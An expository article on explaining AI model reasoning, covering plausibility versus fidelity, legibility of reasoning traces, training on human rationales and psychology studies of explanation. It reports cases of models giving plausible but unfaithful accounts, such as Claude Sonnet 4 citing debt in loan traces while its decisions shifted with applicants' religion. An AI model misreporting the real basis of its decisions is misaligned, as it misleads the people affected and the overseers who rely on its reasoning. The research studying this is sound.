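# How explanations of model reasoning can be understandable to people without imitating human wording

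## Explanations, their wording and what they describe

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why and how the model produced it. Researchers such as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. People want such accounts for practical reasons. A doctor may need to know what a model's diagnosis is based on before acting on it, and an engineer who finds a wrong answer wants to know what to repair.

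One way to get explanations that people can understand is to train a model to write what a person would have written. Another is to leave the wording open and check whether people can use the explanation and whether it matches what the model computed. The second approach raises three questions: what makes an explanation understandable, whether its wording can be judged separately from its truth, and how prose, programs, diagrams and other formats compare in what they can express and how accurately they describe a model.

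### What there is to explain

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Modern language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers do not write the rules such a network follows, so nobody can look them up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training algorithm instead shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections, or weights, when the network makes mistakes.

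While a trained model answers a question, its weights stay fixed, but its activations change with each input. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers, which each layer recalculates. An activation is one such list, at one layer and one position in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, places activations between the words that go in and the words that come out. An explanation of the model's reasoning is ultimately about these activations, which people cannot read without special tools.

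Many current models also write at length before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might first work out that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides, and only then answer 30 cm. The trace usually improves the answer, and Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use an analogy to show why. Imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, leave out the mental arithmetic between them, and perhaps use abbreviations that mean something only to you. A language model works under a similar constraint. It computes one token, adds it to the text, and starts again from the longer text:

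S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

Here S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ means appending the new token. Only the text carries information from one step to the next.

A text can carry a computation without describing it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. A program could compute them one after another and record 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A second program could add 10 to every number it records and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back, so its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both programs arrive at 42, but a reader who took the second record at face value would misread every entry, and neither record contains the formula. Because the example is constructed, it shows only that such texts are possible. Experiments are needed to find out how often real traces behave this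 way.

The usual training of reasoning models does little to rule out reasoning that people can't follow. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule assigns a reward to each output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format. Neither part graded the reasoning, so a trace that led to the right answer in the required format earned full reward whether or not a person could follow it.

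### One loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. Her income and debts made no difference. Here are four explanations the bank might receive.

| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent wording** | "The model declined the loan because of the applicant's postcode. With the same finances and another address, it would have approved it." | "The model declined the loan because the applicant's debts are high for her income. With lower debts, it would have approved it." |
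| **Awkward wording** | "Decline. Cause pcode. Swap pcode: approve. Swap debt: still decline." | "Decline. Cause debt. Swap debt: approve. Swap pcode: still decline." |

The rows differ in form, which is how an explanation is worded or laid out, and the columns differ in content, which is what a reader who accepts the explanation comes to believe about the model. Anyone can see the differences in form by reading, but to find out which content is true, someone has to submit the same application to the model with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. If a bank asked its customers which explanation they preferred, they might well choose a fluent false one over an awkward true one.

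In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and submitted pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first application and approved the second. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both reasoning traces, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either trace. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses. The effect is small, and most decisions did not depend on religion. The method compares only inputs and outputs, so it cannot establish what happened inside the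 model. But it does show that a model can give a sensible explanation about debt for a decision that depended on something else.

All four explanations in the table are prose. The bank could also have received the true content in another format, meaning another kind of object, such as a rule ("if the postcode is on this list, decline"), a sheet that assigns points to each item on the application, or a flow chart. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models, sorts explanations into fourteen categories, including decision rules, decision trees, graphs, heatmaps, typical examples and text in ordinary language. Changing the format can also change the content. For example, the sheet of points includes a number for every item, which the sentence about the postcode lacks.

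### Plausibility and fidelity

The most important distinction in this field is between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people, and its fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) framed the distinction in a way that later work has mostly kept. Many papers, including that one, call the second property faithfulness and use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how often an explanation that can make its own predictions, such as a list of rules, agrees with the model.

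Plausibility and fidelity can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training guarantees fidelity. They regard high plausibility with low fidelity as possibly the worst case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, may act on reasons the model never used.

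They conclude from this that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its fidelity. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The loan case supports this, because a person can discover that the postcode mattered by resubmitting the application, while reading the explanation only provides a hypothesis to test.

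Usefulness is no substitute either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. When the answer is correct it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones, and they would make better decisions as a result. Every one of those explanations would still be false. (A stricter test of understanding asks whether a reader can predict what the model will do, a property known as simulatability.)

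Barez and colleagues say an accurate explanation needs a correct simplified model of the causes, not every internal calculation, and they list four conditions. The reasons in the explanation must make a difference to the answer. The answer must depend on those reasons and not on some other route. The explanation must leave out no critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. This last condition fits poorly with the others, and they grant that it is not strict, because a model can reason badly. The true explanations in the loan table have fidelity because they report a bad reason.

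In practice, fidelity comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so on some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is accurate enough for a given task and range of inputs. Researchers also cannot measure fidelity directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

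### Legibility

A third property, legibility, is how easily a reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 (gibberish or a language other than the user's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), using an LLM judge, a language model that grades text in place of a human reader. A trace can get the full score even if its reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the final answer. On hard problems, five reasoning models averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum.

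A reader can understand every step of a model's reasoning and may still not know which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined a trace in which a model checked its own work on a geometry problem. It wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might lie in the coordinates of one point. The two remarks look equally important. Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from each place in the trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first remark did not change the rate, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. LLM judges that read only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable score.

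Legibility and fidelity may rise together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for fidelity alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training only for correct answers lowered them by 2.1. These differences are modest, and an LLM judge assigned the legibility scores.

### Explaining and justifying

Much confusion about explanations comes from questions like "Why did the model answer 30 cm?", which can be requests for the process that led to the answer or for reasons to believe it. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) distinguish explanation, which is about why a behaviour occurred, from justification, which is about why it is correct.

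The triangle derivation is a good justification. Anyone can check it, and it would remain correct even if the model had recalled the answer from its training data and written the steps without using them. Showing that it also explains the model's answer requires evidence that the answer depends on those steps. In the loan case, the applicant's debts may really be too high. The fluent false explanation would then be a fair justification for declining the loan, but still a false account of why the model declined it. If she pays off her debts and applies again from the same address, the model will reject her again.

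Readers easily take human wording in an explanation as a sign of human-like reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which both laypeople and computer-science students attributed human-like mental qualities to AI systems based on their explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in natural language. A first-person paragraph makes it easy to suppose that someone is reporting their own deliberations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that a doctor who accepts such a paragraph without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

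### Why human wording settles so little

A model can explain its arithmetic in human wording without describing how it reached the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the activations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found paths working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. The model's description is a correct way to add, and a grader who compared it with a teacher's answer would give it full marks.

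People also understand many things that are not written in sentences. A chess diagram shows a player the whole position at a glance, while a paragraph listing the square of every piece would be slower to read and harder to check. The equation a² + b² = c² is clearer to most people who use it than the same relation in words. Both require training. A diagram means little to someone who does not know how the pieces move, so whether an explanation is understandable always depends on what the reader has learned. Compact notation can also be wrong. A flow chart showing that the loan applicant was declined because of her debts would be easy to follow and just as false as a paragraph giving the same reason.

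## Training explanations to match what people write

The most direct way to get explanations in human wording is to collect them from people and train a model to produce similar ones. Annotators, often crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, see a question and its answer, then write a reason for the answer or highlight the words that support it. Either result is called a human rationale. Researchers train a model, called a generator, to reproduce these rationales, then test it on new questions by measuring how much its output overlaps with what people wrote or highlighted.

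The main historical collection of written reasons is e-SNLI, from 2018. It covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), e-SNLI has about 570,000 problems, with one written explanation for each training problem and three for each evaluation problem. In a typical problem, the premise "A dog carries an object in the snow" and the hypothesis "A dog is asleep in its dog house" are labeled a contradiction. A good reason is that a sleeping dog can't carry anything.

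A generator learns such reasons one token at a time. Let x be the premise and hypothesis, y the label, and e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub> the tokens of the explanation that a person wrote. Training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(e<sub>t</sub> | x, y, e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>t−1</sub>)

where P is the probability that the generator assigns to the person's next token, given the problem and the person's tokens so far. L would be zero if the generator predicted the whole explanation with certainty. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, described training of this kind as the dominant way to produce written explanations at the time.

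### Scoring by overlap

Highlighted words are easier to score than sentences. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets with human highlights into one format, so that researchers could compare methods on the same terms. One of their scores, token F1, works as follows. Suppose a person highlights "asleep in its dog house" in the hypothesis above, and a model highlights "is asleep in its". They share three words. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also chose, 3/4, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model found, 3/5. F1 combines them:

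F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

A stricter score divides the number of shared words by the number of words that either the person or the model highlighted. Here that is 3/6, which narrowly fails because a match must score above 0.5. A model that highlighted only "asleep" would get an F1 of 0.33, even though that word is enough to rule out a dog that is carrying something.

| Dataset | Task | Training items | Average length (tokens) | F1 between people | F1 of best baseline model |
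|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Findings of medical trials | 7,958 | 4,761 | not measured | 0.47 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 6,363 | 3,583 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 97,957 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 24,029 | 303 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 8,733 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
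| e-SNLI | Language inference | 911,938 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

These figures come from DeYoung and colleagues, whose count for e-SNLI is higher than the original's 570,000 problems. The baseline models, which select words or sentences outright, came close to human agreement on FEVER and e-SNLI but fell far short of it on BoolQ and the film reviews.

Counting the words an explanation shares with a human-written one is a poor way to score it. One e-SNLI problem asks whether a man in an oven mitt who is about to cook meat is cooking something to eat. The crowdworker's explanation mentioned the meat, the kitchen and the oven mitt. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." The two share only the words "is", "to", "food" and "eat", yet two of three judges preferred GPT-3's. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*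 (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) scored four newer models against e-SNLI with BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1. All four scored between 0.03 and 0.05. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* calls automatic scoring on e-SNLI unreliable for this reason, and notes that researchers instead check 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

### What the generator learns

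The formula for L includes the question, the answer and a person's words, but not the activations of the model that chose the answer. Even with better scoring, the generator would therefore learn what people would say about an answer, which may not match what the model computed.

Suppose a classifier's training data included many hypotheses about sleeping, nearly all labelled as contradictions. The classifier has learned to ignore the premise and answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "asleep". It correctly answers "contradiction" for the example of the dog in the snow. The generator receives the two sentences and the answer, and writes "A dog cannot carry something while asleep", an explanation that GPT-3 actually wrote for this problem in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study. The explanation is true and readable, and it would score well against a crowdworker's. But a reader will wrongly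 conclude that the classifier compared the two sentences.

If the premise is changed to "A dog is snoring in its dog house", the hypothesis is true, but the classifier still outputs "contradiction", which no one would have expected from the earlier explanation. More human rationales wouldn't help, because the people who write them have never seen the classifier. The accurate explanation, "The hypothesis contains the word 'asleep'", would score lower because it differs from theirs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive explanations can hide this kind of shortcut, known as a spurious correlation.

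Wiegreffe and colleagues found something similar. They gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each problem and asked it only for a reason. Answering on its own, GPT-3 was right on 50.8% of the commonsense questions and 46% of the inference problems, so about half the time it had explained an answer it would not have given. People rated those explanations about the same as the rest on most qualities. GPT-3 was imitating a few examples in its prompt and had no special training on rationales, but here too a good explanation could support an answer the model would not have given. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) instructed models to argue that an answer was plausible, and separately that it was implausible, "no matter what". The resulting rationales shifted people's judgments of plausibility.

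Highlights that match people's aren't reliably faithful to the model either. On the medical trials, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by a classifier's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word. The ranking matched the human highlights fairly well (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.01 for a random ranking), but deleting the top-ranked words left the classifier's confidence practically unchanged. This classifier was poor at its task, however, and on e-SNLI a single method did best both at matching people and at finding words that mattered to the model, so agreement and fidelity sometimes occur together.

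The reasons people give may not describe their own thinking. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. A generator that copies human rationales perfectly would also copy the habit of giving convincing reasons that don't describe the thinking behind a choice.

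### Human text as an answer key

Scoring an explanation by its overlap with human text assumes that the human text is the best explanation available. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by showing crowdworkers two explanations of the same correct answer, one from GPT-3 and one that crowdworkers had written for an existing dataset, and asking which was better. They used 250 problems per dataset and three judges per problem. CoS-E and ECQA both contain explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The figures are the percentages of judgments that favored GPT-3's text and the dataset's text, and the rest were ties.

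| Dataset | Prompt with crowd-written examples | Prompt with researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 45 to 20 | 79 to 7 | 94 to 3 |
| ECQA | 34 to 53 | 46 to 45 | 70 to 20 |
| e-SNLI | 25 to 64 | 41 to 50 | 43 to 50 |

For the last column, GPT-3 wrote five explanations per problem. A second model, trained on people's judgments of which explanations were acceptable, picked one of the five.

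CoS-E did so badly because many of its explanations are poor. For a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, the answer is "meow" and CoS-E's explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". When GPT-3 had CoS-E examples in its prompt, it copied a recurring phrase about how "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. A generator that reproduced CoS-E exactly would get a perfect overlap score but lose most comparisons with GPT-3. On e-SNLI, though, the crowdworkers' explanations consistently beat GPT-3's. The judges often disagreed with one another, and they found that GPT-3's explanations added less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI.

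More recent comparisons, with other tasks and newer models, also show no general advantage for human text. In *ChartQA-X* (2025), five people compared explanations of charts without knowing their source, and about 68 of the 100 explanations they preferred came from models. Their main complaint about the rejected ones was that some were far too long. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six annotators rated explanations for ten claims on a five-point scale. They found ChatGPT's explanations more persuasive than those of human experts (4.12 against 3.67) but hardly any sounder (3.67 against 3.63). Both samples are tiny, but the second result is evidence against treating persuasiveness as a measure of quality.

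*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) goes further and assesses explanations against a list of criteria instead of a human answer key. The researchers collected 26,000 explanations from seven people and six models, and applied the same criteria to a subset from both groups. Few were bad. The bad ones from models were nearly always too wordy, while those from people tended to lack coherence or, among the language experts, to contain grammatical errors. The criteria cover language and content but leave out fidelity, which the researchers considered too specific to AI models for a general list.

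Human explanations can also serve as an answer key only if people agree on them. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked three annotators to highlight the evidence for and against claims about climate change. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or time period given. When annotators disagree this much, a model's highlights that differ from their average may be a mistake or may reflect another reasonable view.

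### What imitation does well

Human rationales can teach a model which parts of a text matter. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) trained a text classifier's attention on passages that people had highlighted. Human judges then found that the passages it selected supported its decisions better than those from a classifier without this training. Some of the ERASER models have a stronger safeguard, because one part selects words and another answers from those words alone. The highlights therefore show which words the answer could depend on, although the second part might still use them in a strange way, such as relying only on "asleep" when given both "carries" and "asleep". Training the selector on human highlights raised its token F1 on e-SNLI from 0.38 to 0.69 and slightly improved the answers, but both scores fell a little on the film reviews.

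Written reasons can also help. Dhaini and colleagues added explanations to the input of four small classifiers. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and those from GPT-4o mini, the most helpful of the models, raised it by about 19. On 750 health claims, the model-written explanations helped more than the human ones. The e-SNLI comparison may be unfair, because the researchers told the models not to hint at the label, while crowdworkers often revealed it with phrases such as "not necessarily", which suggests the neutral label. But in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on rationales sometimes lowered a model's performance and sometimes made the model more reliable.

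Imitation also produces readable text from the start. This is useful to people who want a justification, such as a student who doesn't see why the two sentences about the dog conflict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* accepts such uses, along with suggesting hypotheses and helping annotators, as long as nobody treats the text as the source of the decision.

### How much current models still need human rationales

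Models no longer need hundreds of thousands of human rationales to write fluent reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues put between 8 and 24 examples in each prompt. Dhaini and colleagues used either four examples or none, and found little difference between the two. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave several Claude models between 3 and 300 worked examples, and the models generally performed better when another model had written the rationales. Developers can also train reasoning without grading it against human text, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. All these models still depend on human explanations, because they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, also start their training from summaries in ordinary prose.

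Human text remains more important for testing than for training. Brandl and Eberle still use agreement with human highlights as the plausibility score for recent open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma3. Sometimes the reference text is partly machine-written. For *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a dataset about images with unexpected outcomes, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the human explanations, which raised their average specificity from 2.29 to 3.63 out of 5.

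Some researchers want more human rationales in training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers and explain their grades. These graders can reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons, and training them on human reasons improved their verdicts. Even the strongest models gave reasons consistent with the human ones less than 40% of the time, so the paper concludes that models can't yet replace the human annotators. Some of the mismatch may be legitimate disagreement, and the comparison covers only the reasons the graders wrote down, which may not be the ones that determined their verdicts.

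## What makes an explanation understandable to people

If agreement with human text is a poor measure of an explanation, researchers need another account of what helps people understand one. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied this, mostly by looking at how people explain everyday events to each other. Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from this literature in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

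An explanation can draw on how people explain things without imitating their wording. Most of Miller's findings are about which facts an explanation should include, and he notes that it need not be in natural language. In his running example, a person asks a program why it concluded that a creature in a picture had eight legs instead of six, and the program answers by highlighting the legs it counted.

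### Answering the reader's question

Miller's first finding is that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened instead of Q, the alternative they expected, even if they don't mention Q. Miller's imaginary program sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by features such as legs, eyes and wings. Suppose it labels a picture as a fly. Someone who expected a beetle needs to know that the creature has five eyes, while beetles have two. Bees also have five eyes, so someone who expected a bee needs to know that the creature has two wings and no stinger.

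A question that names a specific alternative is often easier to answer than an open one. *Explainable AI* (2017) takes this argument from Lipton, who pointed out that the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ and can ignore every cause they share. In the loan case, an applicant who asks why the model declined her rather than approved her only needs to hear about her postcode, not everything the model computed.

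People don't always prefer explanations that name only the factor that differs between two cases. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, people who compared two cases preferred explanations that combined several relevant factors. The suggested reason is that the differing factor could not have produced the effect alone. Naming only the difference may therefore be the quickest way to answer a question but still leave the reader wanting a fuller explanation.

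Explainers also leave out what they assume the listener knows. In Miller's example, a faulty seal is a better explanation for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was certainly a cause and the seal only a likely one, but everyone already knows that air contains oxygen. Statistics alone also tend to make unsatisfying explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam wants to know what caused her mark, so it will not help to tell her that most students scored about 50%.

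Some of these preferences make false explanations easier to accept. According to a theory that Miller reviews, people more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Most people expect a bank to decline applicants with high debts, so before testing either explanation in the loan case, they are likely to accept the false one more readily than the true one.

### Few causes

People often prefer explanations with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. One alien had two symptoms, and either a single disease could cause both or two other diseases could cause one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

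That choice might be sensible, because having one disease is normally more likely than having two. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently,

P(single disease) = 50/750 ≈ 0.07

P(both other diseases) = 610/750 × 620/750 ≈ 0.67

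When the numbers made the two-disease explanation ten times as likely as the single-disease one, over a third of the students still found the single disease more satisfying. That fraction is rough because only 18 students saw each version. Across all eight versions, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about four times as likely as the complex one. Most of them could multiply probabilities correctly when asked to. In later experiments, students who chose a simple but unlikely explanation overestimated how common its cause was. Students stopped favoring the simple explanation when the numbers made it clear that the complex one was likelier.

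Part of the reason may be that people overlook what an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, consider an antique clock with two faults. Cause A would produce both, while B and C would produce one each. Suppose each cause is present in 80% of clocks. The chance of A without B or C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, and the chance of B and C without A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The explanation with more causes is four times as likely because it requires one cause to be absent instead of two, and each cause is absent in only 20% of clocks. In three studies with 982 people, participants tended to ignore the absences even when the explanations mentioned them. They did better when the researchers made the absences more relevant, such as by describing them as causes of other effects.

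Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people's preference for simpler explanations depends on how many causes an explanation leaves unexplained, rather than on how many it includes. By this measure, a long chain of steps that all follow from one starting point is simple. This matters for explanations of models, which often have to describe many steps.

The alien experiments may exaggerate the preference for simple explanations. They are artificial so that nobody can draw on prior knowledge. Zemla and colleagues instead used real questions, such as why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* describes this work as a challenge to the earlier findings, and *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* reports that people have found more complex explanations more satisfying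 in natural settings. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference was strong when two causes would each explain a separate effect, modest when two causes jointly explained one effect, and reversed in a third arrangement. But Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, found in preregistered experiments that people kept favouring simpler explanations of uncertain data even when doing so hurt their performance.

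A model's decision may have many causes. Suppose a bank's model deducts a few points for each of a dozen items on an application, and the total falls far short of approval. Improving any one item would not get the application approved. A letter that listed only the applicant's debts would be short and easy to accept, but it would leave out most of the reasons.

Miller describes an experiment in which leaving out causes did hurt understanding. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the causes they included. People formed the most accurate picture of the system from explanations that were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. Completeness helped more than correctness. Explanations that were correct but left a lot out were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification.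 The researchers advised being correct and complete without overwhelming the reader, but acknowledged that these aims aren't always compatible.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

How much information overwhelms a reader depends partly on memory. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, but an item can be large if it is familiar. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters and three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Psychologists call such a unit a chunk. This suggests that an explanation could fit more into a reader's memory by defining new concepts and referring to them by name.

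In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this idea along with two other sources of difficulty. Their explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. For example, the system might recommend dairy or vegetables if an alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine-learning system. They used aliens for the same reason as Lombrozo, and gave participants a dictionary of the terms, such as which foods are grains.

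Participants predicted what the system would recommend (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules (verification), or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation (counterfactual). The researchers ran three experiments, on length, new concepts and repetition, and ran each one with recipes and again with medicines. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of the six combinations, and analysed answers from the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes over any answer.

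| Change to the rules | Range tested | Added seconds per answer | Added difficulty (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.0–1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2 or 5 terms | 1.6–2.4 | 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 5.9–6.0 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | — | −7.9 to −13.0 | −0.12 to −0.23 |
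| One more repetition of a condition | 2 to 5 appearances | 0.9–1.9 | 0.06–0.07 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added about 10. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both recipes and medicines. The effect of length was significant for only one of them (the paper's text and table disagree about which), and the effect of repetition for neither. People's difficulty ratings followed a similar pattern, though participants may have preferred whatever let them finish sooner, because faster work paid better.

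None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and suspect that harder rules therefore slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. Counterfactual questions, however, took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. This is a little discouraging, since the loan applicant's question about what would have happened with a different postcode is counterfactual.

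The comparison between concepts and length isn't quite even. Participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skip lines that didn't apply. Some of the extra time may therefore come from extra reasoning steps rather than from the concepts being new.

Surprisingly, people answered more slowly when the rules used a named concept than when they spelled out the same conditions each time, even though spelling them out made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that a named concept may force readers to look in two places, first for the definition and then for the rule that uses it. Familiarity may also matter. "FBI" is easy to remember because readers already know it, while these participants met each concept for the first time and had little chance to practise. The experiment therefore shows that new concepts slow readers at first, but it can't show whether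 they help after a week of use.

In informal trials before the main experiments, people seemed to find a list of rules easier to follow than the same rules in paragraphs. Layout and colours also affected speed and accuracy. The trials were small, but they are direct evidence that ordinary prose isn't always the easiest format to read.

### Ratings of reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are usually prose, but they can be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about which events happened at the same time. The first kind came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o mini wrote the second and third by summarising R1's traces and by explaining R1's answers afterwards. A simple algorithm produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts from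 each question's passage.

The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. Training on R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, and training on the algorithm's traces helped least. They also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, and showed each person five examples. People's ratings reversed this order. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, while the algorithm's traces scored between 4.56 and 4.86, and the summaries and explanations mostly fell in between. People also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding.

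So text that is good for training a model can be tiresome to read. The study can't show which feature of R1's traces made them tiresome. R1 tends to be wordy, and GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep its summaries under 100 words, so length alone could account for much of the difference. The researchers also tested only the difference between R1's traces and the algorithm's for statistical significance. In Emmons and colleagues' study, an LLM judge gave reasoning models nearly full marks for legibility. Human readers were less generous here, although the tasks and questions were different.

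These scores are participants' ratings, and nobody tested whether the participants had understood the reasoning. They rated "faithfulness" by judging whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it was consistent with the facts in the passage. A trace could get full marks on both and have no connection to what the model computed. Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The traces written by the algorithm, rather than by a language model, scored 4.86 on this item, the highest rating in the study.

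### Feeling that one understands

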